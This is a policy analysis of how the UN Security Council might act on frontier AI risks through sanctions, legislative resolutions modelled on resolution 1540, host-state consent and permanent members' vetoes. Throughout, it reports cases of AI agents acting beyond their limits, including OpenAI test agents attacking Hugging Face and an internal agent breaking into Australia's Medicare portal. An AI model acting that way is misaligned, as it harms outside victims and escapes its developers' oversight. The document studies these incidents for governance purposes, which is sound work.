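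The last step, bringing the declaration to the Council, would be the easiest. The Council's president could invite the official to brief members, or the Secretary-General could raise the matter under Article 99, and no permanent member could veto the meeting.

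## How could the Council reach private companies that hold the capability?

Even after an official brought an AI emergency before the Council, members would need a way to make a company act, because the Charter binds states. The Council does sometimes address groups other than states directly, as in 2020, when it demanded a ceasefire from armed groups as well as governments. The ICJ observed in its 2010 Kosovo opinion that such demands were not uncommon. But the Council cannot itself fine a company or switch off a server. In practice, it can put a company on a sanctions list, which governments then enforce, or order all governments to regulate what the company does.

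### Putting a company on a sanctions list

The Council sets up a separate sanctions regime for each danger, such as North Korea's weapons programmes, and decides what conduct can get a person or company listed under it. The listing process is similar under most regimes.

1. A government proposes a name, with its evidence, to the regime's committee, on which all fifteen Council members sit.

2. The committee decides by consensus. In the committee on the Islamic State and al-Qaida, a name goes on the list if no member objects within ten working days.

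3. Every state must then freeze the company's money and other assets on its territory, and stop its own citizens and firms from making funds available to the company.

4. Banks carry out the freeze under national law, so it works poorly where that law is weak.

5. A company that wants to come off the list can apply through a contact point in the UN Secretariat. Those on the Islamic State and al-Qaida list can go to an independent ombudsperson.

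The Council can also name companies in a resolution, which does not need consensus.

Most companies on UN sanctions lists have been traders or shippers working for a government or armed group under sanctions. The North Korea committee listed the country's main arms dealer, Korea Mining Development Trading Corporation, in 2009. In 2014 it listed Ocean Maritime Management, which operated a ship that Panama had caught carrying Cuban weapons under sacks of sugar. In 2007 the committee on the Democratic Republic of the Congo listed two gold traders in Uganda.

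Al-Barakaat is a closer parallel to an AI developer because it was a business with ordinary customers in many countries. The Somali group ran money transfers and telephone services, and the al-Qaida committee put it on its sanctions list in November 2001 at the United States' request. Staff of the US commission on the September 2001 attacks later reported that investigators had not established the group's alleged link to terrorism. In 2008 the EU's highest court annulled the European freeze on the assets of a Swedish foundation connected with the group, because the foundation had not had a chance to answer the evidence.

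A sanctions listing would probably destroy a frontier developer, because customers everywhere would have to stop paying it and cloud companies would probably have to stop supplying its computing power. But the asset freeze would not delete copies of its models, and it could drive away the staff who keep them secure.

Existing sanctions regimes cover particular conflicts and groups. A developer that knowingly sold hacking agents to a listed group might qualify for listing, but one that lost control of a test would not. Any committee member could block the listing, including the developer's home state if it had a seat.

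### Ordering every state to pass a law

On 28 September 2001, 17 days after the attacks on the United States, the Council adopted resolution 1373 under Chapter VII. It ordered every state to make the financing of terrorism a crime, freeze terrorists' assets and deny them safe haven. Much of this came from a 1999 treaty that only four states had ratified.

According to *The Security Council as World Legislator* (Marschik 2005), resolution 1373 was the Council's first legislative resolution, creating general and abstract obligations. In the 1990s the Council had set up tribunals, administered territories and drawn borders, but always in response to a conflict in a particular place.

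In April 2004, the Council declared the proliferation of weapons of mass destruction a threat to international peace and laid down binding rules under Chapter VII, according to Chatham House, a London think tank. Pakistan had recently broken up a proliferation network that involved its own nationals, and existing treaties mostly dealt with governments' weapons.

UN Security Council Resolution 1540 (2004) gives states three main orders. Paragraph 1 bars them from supporting non-state actors that try to get nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Paragraph 2 requires them to pass and enforce laws that prohibit non-state actors from making, holding or using such weapons. Paragraph 3 requires them to control sensitive items through accounting, physical protection, border checks and export controls with penalties.

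Companies encounter paragraph 3 when they apply to their own governments for export licences. In paragraph 8, the Council only called on states to develop ways to work with industry and inform it of its obligations, and it gave manufacturers no orders. This approach creates a lot of work for governments. In 2016, the committee that monitors the resolution counted 64,076 possible measures, or 332 for each of the 193 member states, according to the notes to Wang's *“Legislative Power” of the United Nations Security Council* (2025).

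Airlines offer a more direct example. In 2014, worried about people travelling to join the Islamic State, the Council called on states to make airlines hand over passenger details before arrival. Resolution 2396 made this mandatory in 2017. This was fairly easy because the UN's civil aviation agency had already made advance passenger information a standard for its members. A duty on states to make AI developers report serious incidents would work in the same way, except that no international agency has yet written a standard for those reports.

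### Resolution 1540 rewritten for frontier AI

Governments could also try to copy paragraph 2 of resolution 1540, the order to prohibit. A version for frontier AI that stays close to the original might read:

> All states shall adopt and enforce effective laws that prohibit any non-state actor from developing, acquiring, possessing, transferring or using a frontier AI model, in particular for terrorist purposes, and from attempting, assisting or financing any of these acts.

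An ordinary company can be a "non-state actor" under resolution 1540, in which the Council defined the term as an individual or entity "not acting under the lawful authority of any State" in the activity concerned. The definition does not require a terrorist purpose. Datan (2005), in *Security Council Resolution 1540*, points out that the resolution does not rely on a definition of "terrorist", and the words "in particular" make terrorism an example rather than a condition.

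A licensed developer almost certainly falls outside the definition of a non-state actor. When the Council debated the draft, the US representative described non-state actors as "those not authorized by the State" (UN Security Council, *4950th meeting*, 2004). So a defence contractor that builds missiles for its government does not breach resolution 1540. If the United States licensed OpenAI and Anthropic, the rewritten clause would not restrict them, however dangerous their models were.

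The clause's effect is less clear where the law requires no licence. On a narrow reading, a company acts under a state's lawful authority only if the state has authorised the activity. Every unlicensed frontier developer would then be a non-state actor, and its government would have to license it or shut it down. On a broad reading, any company that obeys the law has lawful authority, so the clause would cover only those already breaking the law. The question hardly came up in 2004, because no government tolerates a private trade in nuclear weapons, but for AI it would determine whether the clause had any effect.

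The narrow reading is closer to the wording, because doing something that no law forbids is different from acting under a state's authority. But it would still let each government exempt its whole industry by licensing every company in it.

**What would the clause prohibit?** Resolution 1540 deals with weapons, which private citizens have no legitimate reason to own. People use the same AI model for ordinary work, such as writing software and translating letters, and occasionally to plan an attack. The table shows what each verb in the resolution's prohibition would mean for AI.

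| Verb in resolution 1540 | Meaning for an AI model | Who would be affected |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacture, develop | Train a new model or modify an old one | Developers without a licence |
| Acquire, possess | Hold a copy of the model | Cloud companies, universities, anyone who has downloaded it |
| Transport | Copy the model over a network | The same people |
| Transfer | Sell, share or publish the model | Developers who release their models |
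| Use | Run the model, including through a website | Millions of ordinary customers |

The verb "use" causes the most obvious problem. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe is an individual not acting under any state's authority, so a literal reading would make them an offender.

The clause also needs a definition of "frontier", because the most capable models of one year are ordinary a few years later. A threshold based on computing power is easy to write down, but it can become outdated as training gets more efficient. EU law, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, then after two years a developer could match a model at that threshold with a ninth of the computing, about 1.1 × 10²⁴ calculations, and the presumption would not apply.

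A threshold based on what a model can do would last longer, but it needs tests that governments accept. Peru complained in 2004 that the draft of resolution 1540 had no list of controlled materials, which could lead to conflicting interpretations. The Council left such lists to national governments. If it did the same for AI, a government could protect its own developers by setting a high threshold.

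The Council could instead prohibit only certain uses, such as designing biological weapons. Resolution 1540 already requires states to prohibit non-state actors from developing those weapons, whatever tools they use, so an AI-specific ban would mainly add emphasis.

Paragraph 2 would mostly not cover loss of control, because it is about people who set out to do something forbidden. Nobody at OpenAI is known to have ordered the agents to attack Hugging Face in July 2026, and an AI agent is not obviously an "individual or entity". A licence might make the paragraph harder to apply, since the company could say that it had authority to run the test. A prosecutor could reply that this authority did not extend to the break-in, but that would depend on the terms of the licence, which national law would set.

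Under resolution 1540, states report to a committee of all Council members, and the US representative said the draft was "not about enforcement". New Zealand warned that proper verification is very hard to set up under a Council resolution and wanted treaty negotiations to follow. For nuclear and chemical weapons, the Council could rely on inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. AI has no such inspectorate, so under a similar resolution governments would be reporting on their own developers.

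A developer releases an open-weight model by publishing its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone can download and run it. Under the rewritten clause, publication would be a transfer to everyone, including the terrorists the Council had in mind. Unlike uranium, which a government can count and guard, a model that thousands of people have copied cannot be recalled. A ban on possession would therefore be unenforceable for models already released, and it would criminalise many researchers. A ban on publishing future models above a threshold is more practical, though it would only work if every state with a capable developer enforced it.

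Clément Delangue of Hugging Face gave the Council an argument against such a ban. He said that attacks may increasingly come from proprietary systems, while defenders are more likely to use open tools that they can afford, according to Legit.ng's *AI CEOs warn UN council of dangers posed by unchecked artificial intelligence* (2026). The July attack fits this pattern because it came from OpenAI's unreleased tests. But one attack is weak evidence, attackers can also use open tools, and Hugging Face's business depends on open models.

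A better AI clause would start from paragraph 3 of resolution 1540, because its duty to control sensitive items applies regardless of who holds them. The Council could require each state to license anyone who trains a model above an agreed threshold on its territory, and to make licence holders secure the model, keep records and report serious incidents within 24 hours. These duties would reach the companies that matter most, which the rewritten paragraph 2 would exempt. They would still require an agreed threshold and compliance checks by someone other than the host government.

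### Drug makers, oil companies and network owners

The Council has dealt with powerful private industries on health, climate and cyber issues, and mostly it has asked for cooperation. In resolution 2177, on Ebola, it called directly on airlines and shipping companies to keep serving the affected countries, but the call was not binding.

Vaccine makers had much more influence over the course of COVID-19. In resolution 2565 the Council called for partnerships to expand manufacturing, while noting the need to maintain incentives for developing new health products. It took no action on patents. Governments addressed patents at the World Trade Organization, where members agreed in June 2022 that developing countries could authorise production of COVID-19 vaccines without the patent holders' consent.

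The Council has not acted against fossil-fuel companies over climate change. Its 2011 statement and its paragraph on Lake Chad concern the effects of warming on conflict, and neither calls for emissions cuts. The Council has, however, restricted fuel to address a particular threat. In December 2017 it capped North Korea's imports of refined petroleum at 500,000 barrels a year, which obliged governments to stop their traders from exceeding the limit.

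Private companies own most of the networks and software that cyberattacks exploit. With no cyber resolution to put them in, the Council has made its requests about these companies in texts on terrorism. In resolution 2341 of 2017, on attacks against critical infrastructure, it called on states to build partnerships with public and private bodies to share information. In resolution 2396 it encouraged states to work with technology companies on gathering digital evidence. Both texts ask governments to cooperate with companies and leave the companies to decide what they build. (The Council's counter-terrorism bodies have done more detailed work with the industry since.)

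Companies have also spoken at the Council as victims of attacks. At the November 2024 meeting on ransomware, the president of Ascension, an American hospital operator, described an attack on its hospitals. In September 2026, Delangue told the Council by video about an attack on Hugging Face. The head of the company whose agents had carried it out spoke at the same meeting.

A frontier developer has more direct control over the danger than companies in any of these industries. An oil company's product does harm when millions of customers burn it, and a vaccine maker controls the remedy for a disease it did not cause. A frontier developer decides by itself whether to train, test or release a model, and it holds the logs that show what went wrong. This control, and the small number of such companies, makes them easier to regulate than the oil industry if their home governments want to.

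### "The Security Council cannot legislate for the world"

Many governments objected to resolution 1540 on principle, including some that supported its aim. Speaking for Iran, Danesh-Yazdi argued in *Statement by Mr. Danesh-Yazdi on the Draft Resolution on Nonproliferation* that the Charter did not authorize the Council "to act as a global legislature" by imposing obligations on states that had no part in making them. India said that the Council's growing use of legislative powers could upset its balance with the General Assembly, according to the United Nations' *Concerns over Draft’s Implications Balanced by Widespread Agreement with Intent*. South Africa called it unjust and unsustainable for the Council to make every state change its national laws.

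Brazil wanted the text to respect the independence of national parliaments, and Peru wanted a treaty that states could negotiate as equals. Wang counts the Republic of Korea among the states that objected in 2004. In 2025 the country chaired the Council's first open debate on AI, so a government that questions the Council's power to legislate may still want the Council to discuss a danger.

The sponsors replied that treaties were too slow. The United Kingdom said that only the Council could act with the necessary speed and authority, and Russia's representative thought the Council had a duty to act as well as a right to. France argued that the Council was setting goals and leaving each state to choose its own laws and penalties. Spain acknowledged that "the Council is legislating for the entire international community" and said it should therefore consult widely.

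Algeria accepted the resolution as an exception. It said that the Charter gave the Council no mandate to legislate, but that the threat was urgent and no binding standards existed. It asked for a treaty to follow. According to the UN Security Council's record of the vote, Pakistan voted for the text after the sponsors had revised it three times, but insisted that "the Security Council cannot legislate for the world". All fifteen members voted for the resolution.

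Legal scholars disagree over whether the Council had the power to adopt the resolutions. The ICTY judges observed in 1995 that the UN has no legislature in the technical sense, though they were discussing how to set up a court. Wang denies that the Council has acquired legislative power but still considers the resolutions binding, calling them a misuse of power that did not exceed the Council's authority. This is slightly odd, since misuse of power is a reason to annul a decision in many legal systems. It does match the practice of governments, which object to the method and then submit their reports.

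Wang also argues that the Council has largely avoided legislative resolutions in the past decade because it learned from the reaction to resolution 1540, and that changes in world politics have made it impossible to expand its power to legislate. The Council's 2017 order on airline passenger data is a partial exception, but it concerned terrorists and built on an existing standard.

Supporters of an AI resolution could reuse the 2004 arguments that the law has a gap and that treaties are slow, but agreement on the target would be harder to recreate. In 2001 and 2004 the Council was legislating against terrorists and smugglers, whom no government wanted to defend in public. A resolution on frontier AI would affect some of the most valuable lawful companies in the world. France's point that states choose their own laws would reassure the governments that host these companies, but it would also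 weaken the resolution.

The Philippines raised a different complaint in 2004, that a country with no such weapons had the same duties as countries that produced them. Most states have no frontier developer either, and they would have to write licensing laws for an industry they do not have. Those laws would at least stop a developer from moving to a country without rules.

### What the companies and Guterres asked for

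In September 2026 the heads of the AI companies asked governments for rules, mainly common standards. Sam Altman wanted international AI standards, "accurate and speedy" incident reporting, and secure channels for governments and companies to share information about safety incidents, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). Yeni Şafak reported that Dario Amodei wanted common testing standards covering misuse and loss of control. Neither outlet mentions a request for a binding Council resolution.

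Altman also said that labs in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone, and that governments "accountable to the people they serve" must shape them. He reminded members that rival countries had cooperated on powerful technologies before, according to The Korea Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). The day before, Trump had told the General Assembly that he "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI, so the executives were in effect asking for cooperation that their own government opposed.

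Both executives promised to slow down on their own if safety required it, but ABC News noted that both companies had released new models in the week after their calls to "pace the frontier". Bengio told the Council not to accept the companies' claim that they are trapped in a race, because the race "is the product of choices, choices made by the companies themselves". That is a good argument for binding rules, because companies could also choose not to slow down. The companies' requests are still useful to the Council, which found it easier to regulate airlines once a technical standard existed.

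At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, António Guterres asked states to develop within a year a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight (The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). He said power was moving from states to "a small number of companies and persons", and that institutions created after the Second World War, including the UN, were not equipped for this (dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*).

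The next day Guterres told the Council that accountability must extend to the companies that build AI. Xinhua reported that he compared AI with aviation, medicine and nuclear energy, which he said had earned public trust because governments held their makers to account. According to Yeni Şafak, he also urged technology companies to recognise that they may be legally responsible when their products contribute to violations of international law.

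Holding companies legally responsible would mostly fall to national courts. The International Criminal Court can try individuals, including executives, but not companies, and the UN's 2011 principles on business and human rights are not binding. Guterres's comparisons with aircraft, medicines and reactors also suggest regulating companies mainly outside the Council. National regulators license all three, and specialised agencies help to set the international standards. The Council has occasionally backed those agencies with an order, as it did for airline passenger data, but it did not create any of the three systems.

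French president Emmanuel Macron suggested another way to put pressure on companies. According to dpa-AFX, he said in a video message to the Barbados summit that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security before they could sell in a market. Eighteen heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the call. Any government could impose such a condition without a Council vote. The European Union could probably put strong pressure on companies this way, but a small country that tried it alone might lose access to the product.

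## Where would the Council act, and whose consent would it need?

A government can set conditions for selling AI in its own market without anyone's permission. The Security Council has no market or territory, so it has to act through states that do. Its peacekeepers need a country to deploy to, and the customs officers who enforce its arms embargoes work for national governments. Most of its work therefore starts with a specific place and the government there. Chapter VII allows the Council to override that government, but it has not done so over health, climate or cyber threats.

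### Three governments that asked for help

In their joint letter of 29 August 2014, the presidents of Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone asked for a coordinated international effort to end the Ebola outbreak. They also asked for support for societies and economies that were suffering because other countries had restricted trade and transport. The Council noted both requests in resolution 2177 (UN press release).

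The first request led to the UN Mission for Ebola Emergency Response (UNMEER), and the formal steps took three days. On 17 September Ban Ki-moon told the Council and the General Assembly, in the United Nations' *Identical letters dated 17 September 2014 from the Secretary-General* (2014), that he had decided to set up the mission. On 18 September the Council adopted resolution 2177, which does not mention the mission. On 19 September the Assembly unanimously adopted resolution 69/1, *Measures to contain and combat the recent Ebola outbreak in West Africa* (2014), which welcomed Ban's intention and asked him to carry it out promptly.

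The Assembly mattered because it controls the UN's budget, and the planned work would cost almost $1 billion over six months, according to the United Nations' *Gravely Concerned over Ebola Outbreak in West Africa, General Assembly Adopts Resolution* (2014). The mission closed in July 2015.

UNMEER was designed around government consent. The first of its six principles was "Reinforce government leadership". It had its headquarters in Ghana and an office in each of the three countries, and it could deploy elsewhere only if that country's government asked. Two WHO lawyers, Burci and Quirin, wrote in *Ebola, WHO, and the United Nations* (2014) that UNMEER was neither a peacekeeping operation nor a political mission. They also doubted that Chapter VII enforcement had much practical value against a disease, because there was no particular "target" to direct it at.

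The presidents' second request needed the cooperation of governments that had not asked for the Council's involvement. Two months after the resolution, Burci and Quirin found that governments had followed WHO's advice against general border closures unevenly. The 2004 panel on threats had envisioned a tougher approach, in which the Council would help WHO enforce quarantines under Chapter VII, but the Council has never tried this.

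A mission like UNMEER, the UN's Ebola response mission, could help a government after an AI agent had disabled its hospitals or payment systems. The Secretary-General could propose it and the General Assembly could back it, so it would not need a Council resolution. But it would only help the victim recover and would have no power over the developer, just as UNMEER had none over the countries that had closed their borders.

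### Climate language stays with its region

The paragraph on climate change in the 2017 Lake Chad resolution concerned one region, whose governments were already fighting Boko Haram with the Council's support. The 2011 presidential statement was similarly limited. Its passage on climate information, as quoted by Security Council Report, covered matters the Council already had "under its consideration".

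The sponsors of the 2021 draft tried to stay within this pattern. De Coning and Krampe note in *Russia's nyet does not mean climate security is off the Security Council* that the draft was narrower than one Germany had wanted to put forward in 2020. Crisis Group's *How UN Member States Divided Over Climate Security* (2021) calls the 2021 draft relatively modest and says it focused on countries and regions already on the Council's agenda.

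The climate resolution still failed, because it would have made climate risk "a central component" of the UN's conflict prevention in general, in the words of a United Nations press release. Russia's ambassador objected to "a generic, automatic connection" between climate change and security, according to The Independent's *Russia vetoes first-of-its-kind UN resolution linking climate change with security*.

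In November 2025, China's delegate suggested that the Council could analyse climate and security "on a case-by-case basis", in conflicts already on its agenda, according to a United Nations press release. *Climate, Peace and Security in the UN Security Council* (Kyed and Chambers, 2026) counts 11 missions that reflect the subject as a result of this approach, although climate and security has never had a formal thematic mandate.

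The Council adopts regional language more readily, but it can also drop that language more easily because it has to renew each mission's mandate. When members renewed the South Sudan mission in 2025, one delegate called the references to "climate challenges" an "egregious" overemphasis, according to a United Nations summary of the meeting. The 2026 renewal left climate out, and Colombia's delegate warned that this would not remove the problem on the ground, according to a later United Nations summary.

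If armed groups or governments use AI in a war, it could enter the Council's resolutions on that war, as climate change entered its resolutions on the Lake Chad region. Loss of control is not tied to one region in this way. The best-known incidents of 2026 began in American companies' tests and reached whichever systems the AI agents could break into.

### What a state owes when an attack crosses its territory

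The same difficulty is greater with cyber operations. An attacker in one country can rent a server in a second, from a company based in a third, and break into a ministry in a fourth. Each government sees part of the operation, and perhaps none of them ordered it.

Governments have partly answered this by agreeing that states should not knowingly allow their territory to be used for internationally wrongful acts that involve information technology. Security Council Report describes this as one of the norms of responsible state behaviour that the General Assembly has endorsed. A UN group of government experts set out 11 such norms in 2015 and described them as voluntary and non-binding, so a state does not break international law merely by ignoring one.

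The idea behind this norm is older and has a binding source in an ICJ judgment. In October 1946 two British destroyers hit mines in Albanian waters and 44 sailors died. The United Kingdom complained to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union vetoed a draft resolution that blamed Albania. In April 1947 the Council recommended that the two governments take the dispute to the ICJ, which held Albania responsible in 1949. The court concluded that nobody could have laid the mines without Albania knowing, though it did not find that Albania had laid them. It also held that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory against the rights of other states.

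Governments disagree about whether that duty carries over to computer networks. The Netherlands says it does. The United Kingdom, which won the 1949 case, argued in 2021 that state practice had not yet established a specific rule for cyberspace.

The word "knowingly" makes the victim's complaint important, because a complaint gives the host state the knowledge that the norm requires. In 2021 a later group of experts explained that the affected state should notify the state from which the activity comes, which should then take reasonable steps to end it. The group did not expect governments to monitor everything on their networks, and it said that notifying a government does not mean accusing it of the act. If the host state does nothing after a complaint, the victim can write to the Council under Article 35 with a much stronger case.

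The norm fits AI agents imperfectly. An "internationally wrongful act" is normally one for which a state is responsible, so the term would not usually cover a company losing control of a test. The ICJ's 1949 wording would fit better because it refers to acts against other states' rights, whoever commits them.

### Four locations in the Medicare case

An AI system can have four relevant locations: where a developer builds it, where it runs, where copies of its weights are held, and where it does harm. They can all be in one country, but Australia's complaint about an OpenAI agent that entered a statistics portal for Medicare, its national health insurance scheme, shows how they can be in different countries.

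| Location | In the Medicare case | Government whose cooperation matters | What the Council could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | OpenAI, in San Francisco | United States | Investigate under Article 34; recommend talks; order supervision of developers under Article 41 |
| Running | A data centre that public accounts do not identify | The country where the computers are, probably the United States | Ask or order that government to have logs preserved or a system disconnected |
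| Copies of the weights | OpenAI and its computing suppliers, as far as is known | Every country where a copy is stored | Order all states to make holders secure them |
| Harm | The Medicare statistics portal | Australia | Meet on Australia's complaint; offer help if Australia asks |

Only the United States can readily make OpenAI change how it trains and tests models. Australia can still put pressure on the company, and so far has mostly dealt with it directly. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, a timeline based on documents tabled in parliament, shows that the Australian Signals Directorate, an intelligence agency, contacted OpenAI's Australian team and then helped arrange a call with the company's security staff in San Francisco. The contacts it lists up to 19 September include no US government office.

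An Article 34 investigation would look for the causes here, and it would need much more than permission to visit. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, OpenAI said it was using about 7,000 dedicated processors to review some 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. UN investigators could not repeat that work on their own, so they would have to rely on the company's searches and would need enough access to check them. The US government could refuse to help them get that access.

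The place where an agent runs matters most during an incident, because whoever controls the computers can switch the agent off. If the Medicare agent ran in Texas, its location brings in no second government. If OpenAI had used a data centre in the Gulf, the government there could also have ordered the operator to keep the logs or cut the connection. The Council could in principle order the same steps under Article 41, though hardly in time, since the agent broke in on 19 June and OpenAI had documented the incident internally only by 12 August.

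A model can run only where there is a copy of its weights, but a copy can also sit unused in storage. The Medicare agent was an internal system without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public products, so a stolen copy could be dangerous. A few governments can protect the weights while only the developer and its suppliers have copies, but not once someone publishes them.

**Harm.** Australia is the only government in the table whose consent the Council could count on, because it would be the one complaining. It also has its own laws, and ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that its task force is examining whether anyone committed a crime and whether to refer the case to the police. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, travelled from the United States to answer a parliamentary committee's questions, which is more cooperation than a Security Council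 investigator could be sure of getting.

But Australia knew about the harm only because OpenAI reported it. Kwon agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" if the company had not emailed the agency that runs the portal. OpenAI sent the email to a public inbox on 10 September, and prime minister Anthony Albanese complained about the delay, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. If those organisations are spread over dozens of countries, many governments may have grounds to complain as Australia did.

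This makes a joint complaint the most promising use of the Council. Several affected governments could ask the Council to recommend that the United States notify them of such incidents within a fixed time. They could make the request, and the Council could meet to discuss it, without American consent, but the United States would have to agree to provide the notifications.

### Can the host state say it is nobody else's business?

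The host state can reply that Article 2(7) protects its domestic affairs. By that reasoning, a California company training a model in Texas under American law is as much a domestic matter as a car factory's operations. Michael Kratsios's case against global regulation is in line with this view.

The objection that AI is a domestic matter is strong against a general scheme for licensing developers but weak against a complaint about damage abroad. In 1923 the Permanent Court of International Justice, the ICJ's predecessor, called the limits of domestic jurisdiction "an essentially relative question" that depends on how international relations develop. Once a model breaks into a foreign government's server, its testing is no longer only the host state's concern. A treaty on AI incidents would narrow domestic jurisdiction further, because a state cannot call a matter purely domestic after making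 commitments to other states about it.

The Council has also discussed and criticised domestic matters despite objections from the state concerned. After South African police killed 69 people at Sharpeville in March 1960, South Africa argued that Article 2(7) barred the Council from taking up the subject. The Council adopted resolution 134 anyway, recognising that the situation had led to international friction and might endanger peace if it continued. It did not impose a mandatory arms embargo on South Africa until 1977.

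The objection does not apply to enforcement measures under Chapter VII, and the Council has used such measures against a host state that would not cooperate. Libya refused to hand over two men accused of the 1988 bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland, which killed 270 people. In March 1992 the Council ordered Libya to comply and imposed an air and arms embargo. Libya surrendered the men in 1999, after seven years of sanctions. So the Council can eventually force an unwilling host to comply if the host is isolated and the demand is specific. A demand that the United States or China open an AI training site would be unlikely to pass and hard to enforce.

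A host state can obstruct a mission even after consenting to it. The United States has accused Sudan and South Sudan of delaying the appointment of a UN mission's civilian deputy head and denying visas to its staff, and told them that "Consent cannot become a shield for inaction", according to Radio Tamazuj's *U.S. says UN peacekeeping missions must adapt or close*. Inspectors of AI developers would face the same tactics and some new ones, such as a company's claim that its logs are trade secrets. The United States would find its position on Sudan awkward to defend if it were the host.

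### Does AI have a place?

Yoshua Bengio told the Council in September that the threat from AI "does not respect the borders we defend", The Indian Express reported. If no part of the threat can be tied to a place, the Council's usual methods have nothing to act on. The opposing view is that frontier training, at least, happens in a small number of large buildings that can be located.

The available evidence supports the second view for training. In September 2026, Arab News described the United States and China as the two dominant players in AI. OpenAI and Anthropic are both in San Francisco, Google and Meta are nearby, and DeepSeek and Alibaba are in Hangzhou. Europe has a few serious developers, such as Mistral in Paris, and Google's AI laboratory is headquartered in London.

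The computers are almost as concentrated. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz and colleagues (2025) found that the United States had around 75% of the total performance of about 500 machines, and China had 15%. These shares are a rough guide, because the data covered only 10–20% of the world's capacity and new construction has probably changed the shares since. In the same year, Oxford University researchers counted just 32 countries with data centres specialised for AI.

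The largest data centres are hard to hide because they use as much electricity as a city and show up in building permits and satellite images. Examples include the sites that OpenAI's partners built at Abilene, Texas, xAI built in Memphis, Tennessee, and Amazon built for Anthropic near New Carlisle, Indiana. The Gulf may become a third centre, since OpenAI and its partners announced a large campus in Abu Dhabi in 2025.

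This concentration could weaken. Google has already trained a leading model across several data centres, and in 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained a small one on computers spread over three continents. That model had 10 billion weights, far fewer than the frontier systems of the time are thought to have had. More efficient training also helps smaller sites catch up. For now, though, a developer that wants to lead still needs an enormous amount of computing power, which is cheaper to put in a few places.

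Frontier AI training has a territorial location, but the finished models mostly do not. Millions of people in nearly every country use them, published weights can be anywhere, and an agent can do harm on any connected system. A Council measure tied to territory would have to apply before release, while the model is still in a few buildings and the developer can still change it.

The Council would also need the consent of the fewest governments at the training stage, but it would have little choice about which ones. Ban Ki-moon could run the UN's Ebola mission from Ghana, outside the worst-affected countries, whereas inspectors of a training run would have to enter the country where the computers are. In 2026 that would usually be the United States or China.

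## What follows from permanent members being home to the main AI developers?

The United States and China could each veto a resolution that sent inspectors to its own AI developers. Neither Libya nor the three governments that asked for help with Ebola had that power. But a state may also block a text for reasons that have little to do with protecting itself, and that seems to have happened more often with health, climate and cyber.

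### Where the five stand in AI

After meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November 2026, Donald Trump told reporters that the United States led in AI and China came second, and suggested that nobody else was close (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'*). Trump is not a neutral judge, but the order is right. Stanford University's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, counted 40 notable models from American institutions in 2024, 15 from Chinese and three from French institutions.

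American officials also control much of the hardware that China can buy. The best Nvidia chip available to Chinese companies under licence is the H200, a second-tier product, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to restrict Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres. Treasury secretary Scott Bessent thinks China is "probably many years behind" in making its own chips.

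Chinese models have spread anyway. Frudd reports that Bessent complained that the growing number of foreign models was "predominantly Chinese". Hugging Face used a Chinese model to defend itself in July.

The other three permanent members are far behind. France has Mistral, which trains its own general-purpose models on a much smaller scale than the American companies. Britain hosts Google's London laboratory, but Google's American parent company, Alphabet, decides what the laboratory releases. The British government has more direct influence through its AI Security Institute, which tests some companies' models before release.

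Russia's Sberbank and Yandex build models mainly for the domestic market. In January 2025 the Kremlin published an order from Vladimir Putin telling the government and Sberbank to cooperate with China on AI. Russia can veto any AI measure and has very little AI industry that a measure could hurt.

### Who blocked earlier texts, and were they protecting themselves?

**Climate.** India, China and Russia did not support the December 2021 draft resolution on climate and security. India's ambassador, T. S. Tirumurti, said rich countries were trying to move the subject out of the UN climate talks, where all states decide by consensus, to avoid keeping promises they had made there. China pressed rich countries to deliver the money and emissions cuts they owed. Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, said blaming the climate suited countries that had helped to start the conflicts concerned.

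All three were among the world's four largest emitters of carbon dioxide, so they may have acted out of self-interest. But the draft asked no country to cut emissions, and the United States, the second-largest emitter, voted for it. In 2020, under Trump, the United States had opposed the German draft, and Germany dropped it. American emissions changed little between the two drafts, but a new president had taken office.

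The United States was the main state blocking the COVID-19 ceasefire resolution in 2020. France and Tunisia were drafting it, and China wanted it to express support for WHO. Trump had frozen American funding for WHO in April, accusing it of favouring China, and in May his diplomats rejected a compromise that referred to health agencies without naming WHO. Members later adopted a text that left WHO out. Afterwards the United States regretted the lack of language on transparency and data-sharing, while China's ambassador said that "some country" had politicised the process.

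The virus had first spread in China, so the argument was partly about blame. But China wanted more in the text, and a different government held it up.

**Cyber threats.** Russia put information security on the General Assembly's agenda in 1998 and has wanted to keep it there since. According to Security Council Report, it has feared that the Council would pre-empt the Assembly's working group. The Assembly's talks run by consensus, so Russia can block an unwelcome text there too, without the embarrassment of a veto. Several governments have also accused Russia of major cyberattacks, which it denies. Its argument about the right forum and its interest in avoiding scrutiny both give it reason to keep the subject out of the Council, so nobody can tell which matters more.

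In a newer case, outside health, climate and cyber, the United States and Japan asked the Council in April 2024 to urge states not to develop nuclear weapons for use in orbit. American officials had said that Russia was working on a satellite that could carry one. Thirteen members voted for the draft, China abstained and Russia vetoed it, although a 1967 treaty already bars Russia from putting such weapons in orbit. Russia denied the accusation and said the draft should have covered every kind of weapon in space.

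| Text | Who stood in the way | Stated reason | Was that state the source of the danger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate, 2021 | Russia, with India against | Other UN bodies deal with climate | Partly, as a large emitter |
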